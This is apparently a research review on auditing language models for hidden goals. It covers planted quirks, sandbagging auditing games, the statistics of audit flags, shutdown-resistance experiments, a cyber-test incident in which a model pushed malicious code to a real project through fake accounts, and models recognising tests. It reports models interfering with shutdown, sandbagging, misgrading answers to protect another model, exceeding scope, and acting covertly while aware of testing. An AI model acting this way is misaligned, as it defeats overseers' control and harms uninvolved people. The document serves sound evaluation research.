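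The tools often found a clue that the investigator then failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. Its internal features pointed to the format of programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing models towards honesty made some of them confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The low scores for internal tools therefore partly reflect the investigator's limits, and a more capable investigator might do better with the same clues.

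These hit rates are weak evidence that auditors can detect goals. One of the 14 behaviours is a secret wish for users to become emotionally attached, but others are quirks such as flattery or growing more excitable as a conversation goes on. The researchers checked that each model showed its behaviour, but not whether it was pursuing an outcome. Every model in the collection also has a planted behaviour, so the false-alarm rate can't be measured. An auditor who knew the list of 14 could succeed 71% of the time by naming any ten of them without looking at the model.

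In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to encourage violence or sabotage when a user with extreme views might act in a way that would benefit a particular politician, and included untrained models for comparison. The trained models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations, but in no more than 2.5% when the user didn't hold extreme views and no more than 1% when a different politician would benefit. None of the five kinds of prompting exposed the behaviour unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and the best success rate was then 17%.

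When the auditor also knew what triggered the behaviour, Petri elicited it from the smallest trained model in 40% of 20 audits. But the untrained version of that model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, so an auditor who saw such an answer should have favoured the untrained model by 7 to 4. A trained response to a narrow cue explains these results as well as the goal that the word "loyalty" suggests. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter could give the models a chance to help the politician in a way their training never covered.

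Auditors can also look for hidden behaviours by training a model further. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, for example by failing to mention obvious dangers. The researchers could not tell the models in a pair apart using ten kinds of prompting. They then trained 5% of each model's parameters on examples that showed the behaviour openly, and the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than its partner. To use this method, an auditor must already suspect the right behaviour. The method also measures how readily a model adopts the behaviour, which could reflect a goal or a habit.

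### Audits that include innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made false alarms a central part of its auditing game. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five harmless odd behaviors to mislead the auditors. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three models that were not sandbagging was doing so, and they recommended deploying only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers.

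The innocent models had looked suspicious for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. One was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it seemed to perform badly for its size. Another overused double negatives, a habit the team preparing it chose because they had seen similar habits set off deception probes. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models on correct answers. A single example restored Cedar's hidden abilities, and the auditors caught it. But they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger and ended with two right out of five.

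A less adversarial audit was much more successful. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher and an automated auditor examined five versions of Claude, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that were not. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear examples of sabotage by the other two got lost among about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result shows only that the audit can catch fairly open sabotage.

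Neither game provides usable error rates, and Taylor and colleagues say this about their own. A test that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in 20, and a test that wrongly flags 78% of innocent models would clear two out of two about as often.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Even precise error rates would apply only to models like those in the audit. Szablewski and colleagues used several methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that the quirks appeared about equally often with each method. They then looked for the quirks with *activation oracles*, language models trained to describe another model's internal activity. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had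 learned it by imitating another model's answers. Quirks were also often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into an ordinary stage of training than when they added them afterwards. Tests on models with hastily added quirks may therefore overstate how well tools that read internals work.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give the example of a model trained to answer only yes or no, which then couldn't explain its decisions to an auditor. They also audited 163 models with planted medical biases about patients' race, gender or age. Among those with the racial bias, models that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias. Among those with the gender bias, models that had kept more of their general conversational ability revealed less. Damage can apparently make an audit easier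 or harder, so an evaluator can't correct for it by lowering every hit rate.

Researchers can also let the behaviour develop with less interference. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained on programming tasks that they can pass by cheating, to see whether wider misbehaviour follows. This is closer to what might happen by accident, but the researchers don't choose what the model learns, so they are less sure what an audit should find.

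A large search of prompts can partly answer the question for models that nobody has tampered with. One such search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but found no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters on each behaviour. This produced 64% of the effect of training all of them for the false claims about code, and none for the other two behaviours. The method therefore works on at least one natural behaviour, though not one that looks much like a goal.

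### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a certain dangerous goal, and that a test flags 90% of these models and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 10 have the goal and the test flags 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 108 flags, or about 8%, are correct. A flag has a Bayes factor of 9, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into posterior odds of 1 to 11.

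The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the goal is, which nobody knows. With the same test, half of all flags would be correct if 1 model in 10 had the goal, but fewer than 1% would be correct if 1 model in 1,000 did.

If a second test's mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, two flags have a combined Bayes factor of 81, and three flags from such tests have one of 729. But many mistakes will be related, because the same habit can look like a goal in test after test. Suppose that 5% of the models without the goal have a habit that sets off every test of this kind, and that the remaining false alarms are random. Each test still wrongly flags 10% of the models without the goal, but additional flags provide much less evidence.

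| Flags in a row | Chance of the goal if mistakes are unrelated | Chance of the goal if some habits set off every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 45% | 13% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% |

In the last column, the second flag rules out most of the random false alarms. The third adds nothing, because nearly all the models still under suspicion either have the goal or have a habit that looks like it. A different kind of third test would help much more. If the evaluator makes the supposed outcome worthless, and this test has the same error rates but isn't fooled by the habit, a third flag raises the probability that the model has the goal from 13% to 58%. Requiring several flags also misses more models with the goal, since three tests that each catch 90% of them will all catch the same one only 73% of the time.

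An 8% chance is a good reason to look more closely, because it is eight times the chance for an unexamined model. Studying 108 models to find 9 of the 10 dangerous ones is also much less work than studying all 1,000. The researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' audit needed at most two hours for five models.

Blocking a release because of one flag is harder to justify, because 11 out of 12 blocked models would not have the goal. It could still be right if releasing a model with the goal would do more than 11 times as much harm as blocking one without it. That seems quite possible if the goal is catastrophic and the block lasts a few weeks. Before a permanent ban, an evaluator should want further evidence from tests that fail in different ways.

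Whether to trust a model that passes depends mainly on the test's hit rate. Passing the test in the example lowers the chance that a model has the goal from 1% to about 0.1%. But if a test catches only 10% of the models with the goal, passing it leaves the chance at 0.9% or more, even with no false alarms. Lamerton and Roger's prompts caught none of their models when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, so passing them was no evidence that a model lacked the planted loyalty. A model that notices it is being tested could also be harder to catch than the planted models researchers used to measure the hit rate.

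## Frontier models in safety evaluations

A newly released commercial model has no planted goal against which researchers can check their conclusions, so they have to argue from its behavior in tests. One such argument concerns models that interfered with their own shutdown in 2025, and another concerns a model that attacked a real software project in July 2026.

### Models that resisted being switched off

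The nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their machine would soon shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems. In Palisade's first results, released in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs and its codex-mini in 12, although the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro never interfered when given that instruction, but did in 9 of 100 runs without it. Press coverage such as Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* raised the possibility of a "survival drive".

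Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed a more mundane explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they changed the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped interfering altogether. The models also complied every time the researchers asked them to shut themselves down without giving them another task.

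Palisade also tested firmer wording in its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). One prompt told the model that it "MUST" allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and the firmest added that this should "take priority over literally any other instruction". Interference became rarer, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) then reported more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to, so ambiguous instructions can't explain their behavior.

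The behaviour also doesn't show that the models wish to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had explained it by the goal of finishing the task, and one of Palisade's researchers later agreed that something like a drive to complete tasks accounts for much of it. The table adds a third explanation, a trained habit of finishing tasks, and lists what each explanation predicts.

| What the experimenter does | Goal of staying switched on | Goal of finishing the user's task | Trained habit of finishing tasks |
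|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a shutdown before the task is done | Interferes | Interferes | Interferes |
| Adds that the shutdown matters more than the task | Interferes | Complies | Depends on how training taught it to respond to such wording |
| Asks the model to switch itself off, with no other task | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| Blocks the task without threatening the model | Leaves the obstacle alone | Gets round it | Gets round familiar kinds of obstacle |
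| Announces a shutdown and says that nobody needs the answers any more | Interferes | Complies | Interferes |

The models' compliance when they had no other task is evidence against a strong wish to stay on. They may still have had a weaker one but cared more about obeying a direct request. The 97% figure is harder to interpret. A model that wants to do what the user considers most important should have complied, so either the model's goal was narrower (solving these problems, whatever anyone says) or it was following a habit that the instruction didn't interrupt. Palisade has suggested that such a habit might come from training on maths and programming, which may reward models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions exactly.

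Schlatter and colleagues found that the models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This suggests that the models were responding to cues. The instruction's position shouldn't matter to a model whose goal is to survive or to get the problems solved, but it could easily matter to one that has learned to treat the user's message as the task.

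The last two rows of the table would separate the explanations better. An experimenter could run the fifth, outcome devaluation, by telling the model that somebody else has already solved the problems. She would have to check that the model understood this, as with the rats and the pellets.

A drive to finish tasks would not explain every case of models resisting shutdown, because some have protected other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking another model's wrong answers as correct. It had reasoned that this would raise the other model's score enough to avoid shutdown. In doing so, it failed at its assigned task. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would lead to the other model's shutdown. A model might also be lenient out of habit, so a useful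 control would replace shutdown with some harmless consequence of a low score.

### An attack on a real software project

The second case began as a test of hacking skills by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

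XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake and tried again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

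A simple habit doesn't explain this behaviour well, because the model kept finding different ways to the same result each time it met an obstacle. A third possibility, besides goal and habit, is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. It had called the people it was attacking "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers were still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

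### Replaying the attack

The institute published its findings in October in a summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and a full report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The investigation relied on *compaction*, in which a long-running agent replaces the record of its work so far with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, using another program to generate the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer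 and the scope of the test.

With about four of the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

These results make an innocent mistake an unlikely explanation. If Mythos 5 attacked only when it believed the target was simulated, and still believed this in 80% of runs even after 16 clarifications, the chance of it attacking in all 25 runs would be about 0.4%. Its answers to the separate questions suggest that it actually held this belief in a much smaller share of runs.

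The weak point is that the model may not use the same information when it acts as when it answers a question. Beliefs that researchers decode from a model's activity have the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues have some evidence about this from the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, in which they also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The model became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although it had learned nothing that supported this. Because this belief grew as the attack proceeded, it can't be what started the attack.

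Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be part of it. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that would let the model continue the task, and Mythos 5 gave them more often than less capable Claude models did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably serves to complete assigned tasks, though they had no access to details of the training.

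In Anthropic's earlier study of incidents in its own tests, by contrast, the false belief came from the testers, who had mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that they should. For an evaluator this is clearly right, because a model that adopts whatever belief its task requires will be as hard to stop as one that doesn't care about harm.

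The remaining explanations are a goal and a habit. Mythos 5 ignored facts about the maintainer, as should a model that pursues the flag and gives no weight to strangers, or one that habitually carries on with whatever plan its summary describes. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but that Mythos 5 almost never stopped once it had begun. This fits the habit somewhat better. The replays varied what the model knew about the maintainer, but not the value of the flag. If the summary said that a colleague had already recovered the flag, a model pursuing it should drop the attack, while one following the plan from habit would continue.

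Clarifying that a real person would be harmed made no measurable difference, while an explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. If Mythos 5 had been weighing harm among the outcomes of its actions, the clarifications alone should have had some effect. Its restraint in this setting therefore looks like a response to a cue, even if its pursuit of the flag was goal-directed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prohibition had a prominent section, while the clarifications changed only a few sentences and were easier to overlook. An experimenter could correct for this by putting the facts in an equally prominent section.

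The other models tested in the replays were less extreme. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their behavior was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent for the rest.

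### A hundred other scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges where a model could attack somebody outside the exercise. They ran each challenge several times with most models and read the models' reasoning to learn why those models had not attacked outsiders.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
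|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two models both score zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if one were easier. Its zero is as uninformative as a mouse's zero for the goal of getting cheese in a grid that has no cheese.

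The rates also vary a lot between tests. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The two models rank in the same order in both sets of results, but 30% and 0.3% would lead to very different decisions about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that its test doesn't predict real-world behaviour.

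### Lessons from ape language

In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes sign language. In the best-known anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have invented a compound word or named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had set out to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but when he reviewed the video recordings, he found that Nim was largely responding to his teachers' signing.

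In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), most of them from the AI Security Institute, argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, risks repeating this history. They say the field relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory of what it is testing, and describes behaviour in mentalistic terms, such as wanting or intending, that the evidence doesn't support.

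The shutdown experiments included 100,000 trials, so their results are not anecdotal. Their weakness is that they lacked a control in which an obstacle blocks the task but leaves the model running. Without that control, "shutdown resistance" describes what the models circumvented, but we don't know whether they would have treated any other obstacle the same way. The press then interpreted the term as evidence of a survival drive.

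The July incident began as an anecdote, one transcript among 122 runs of seven models. The replays supplied the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, because they changed one kind of information at a time and used several models. The phrase "motivated reasoning" is still mentalistic, but it can meet Dennett's requirement if it helps predict something new. An experimenter could give Mythos 5 a task that it can complete only if a certain person is real. If the model's errors serve the task, it should now give bad arguments that the person is real. If it merely has a habit of calling strangers simulated, its errors should still favor the conclusion that the person is simulated.

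Anecdotes are also easier to defend in safety work than they were in the study of apes. A Palisade researcher, discussing the shutdown results, called existence proofs useful but not sufficient for understanding a model's behaviour. That seems right. A single attack on a real developer refutes the claim that a model always stays within its limits, and it justifies immediate precautions. But it gives very little evidence about whether the model will attack in a different setting, which is what attributing a goal to the model is supposed to help predict.

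Giving up mentalistic language altogether would also make it harder to predict what a model will do next. An evaluator who recorded only that Mythos 5 submitted a certain piece of code would have no reason to expect the fake accounts that followed. An evaluator who thought it was trying to get the flag would at least expect it to try something else.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these results come from tests, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues separate two kinds of recognition because they can bias results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better than it otherwise would if it thinks somebody is testing its alignment.

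GPT-6 Astra shows the first problem. In 89% of runs of the 100 scenarios, it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and the others in fewer than 10%. But such statements don't excuse an attack. Mythos 5 made such claims about a real person, and OpenAI has found models suspecting a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

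The second problem affects the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Its successors considered this much more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum points out that the two organisations explain the improvement differently. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute says it can't rule out that the models recognised the test.

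For the second explanation to account for the whole drop in the attack rate from 60% to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise about 99.5% of the tests, assuming it never attacked when it recognised a test and was as willing to attack as Mythos 5 when it didn't. That would be difficult but possible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and found unwritten suspicions of being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

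Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a model is harmless if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose a harmful model attacks in 60% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does, while a harmless model never attacks. The table shows how strongly ten tests without an attack suggest that a model is harmless, assuming the harmful model recognises each test independently of the others.

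| Share of tests the harmful model recognises | Chance that it passes all ten | Bayes factor for the harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | About 9,500 |
| 43% | 1.5% | 66 |
| 90% | 54% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

The second row uses a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that reports its safety tests. In 43% of audit transcripts, investigators with tools for reading the model's activity linked its recognition of the test to a concrete choice. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little idea of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The 43% is therefore not quite the number the calculation needs. Tests that resemble one another also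 give less evidence than the table suggests, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

Models that recognise a test don't always behave well. When Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that it still acted covertly and hid its abilities to preserve its deployment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

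A model that behaves better in tests could be pursuing a goal or following a habit. It may behave well to pass the test so that its developers will release it, or the typical features of a test may trigger caution learned in safety training. To tell these apart, an evaluator could convince the model that nobody will use the results. If the model was behaving well in order to pass, its behavior should then get worse. If it was responding to the features of a test, it should stay cautious.

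In a more direct experiment, Anthropic weakened Claude Opus 4.7's internal representations of being tested, and deception rose more than it had in earlier models. This is better evidence than counting how often a model mentions a test, because it shows what the model does when its recognition of the test is weaker. The evaluator still has to rule out general damage to the model, for instance by checking that disturbing unrelated activity to the same extent raises deception less.
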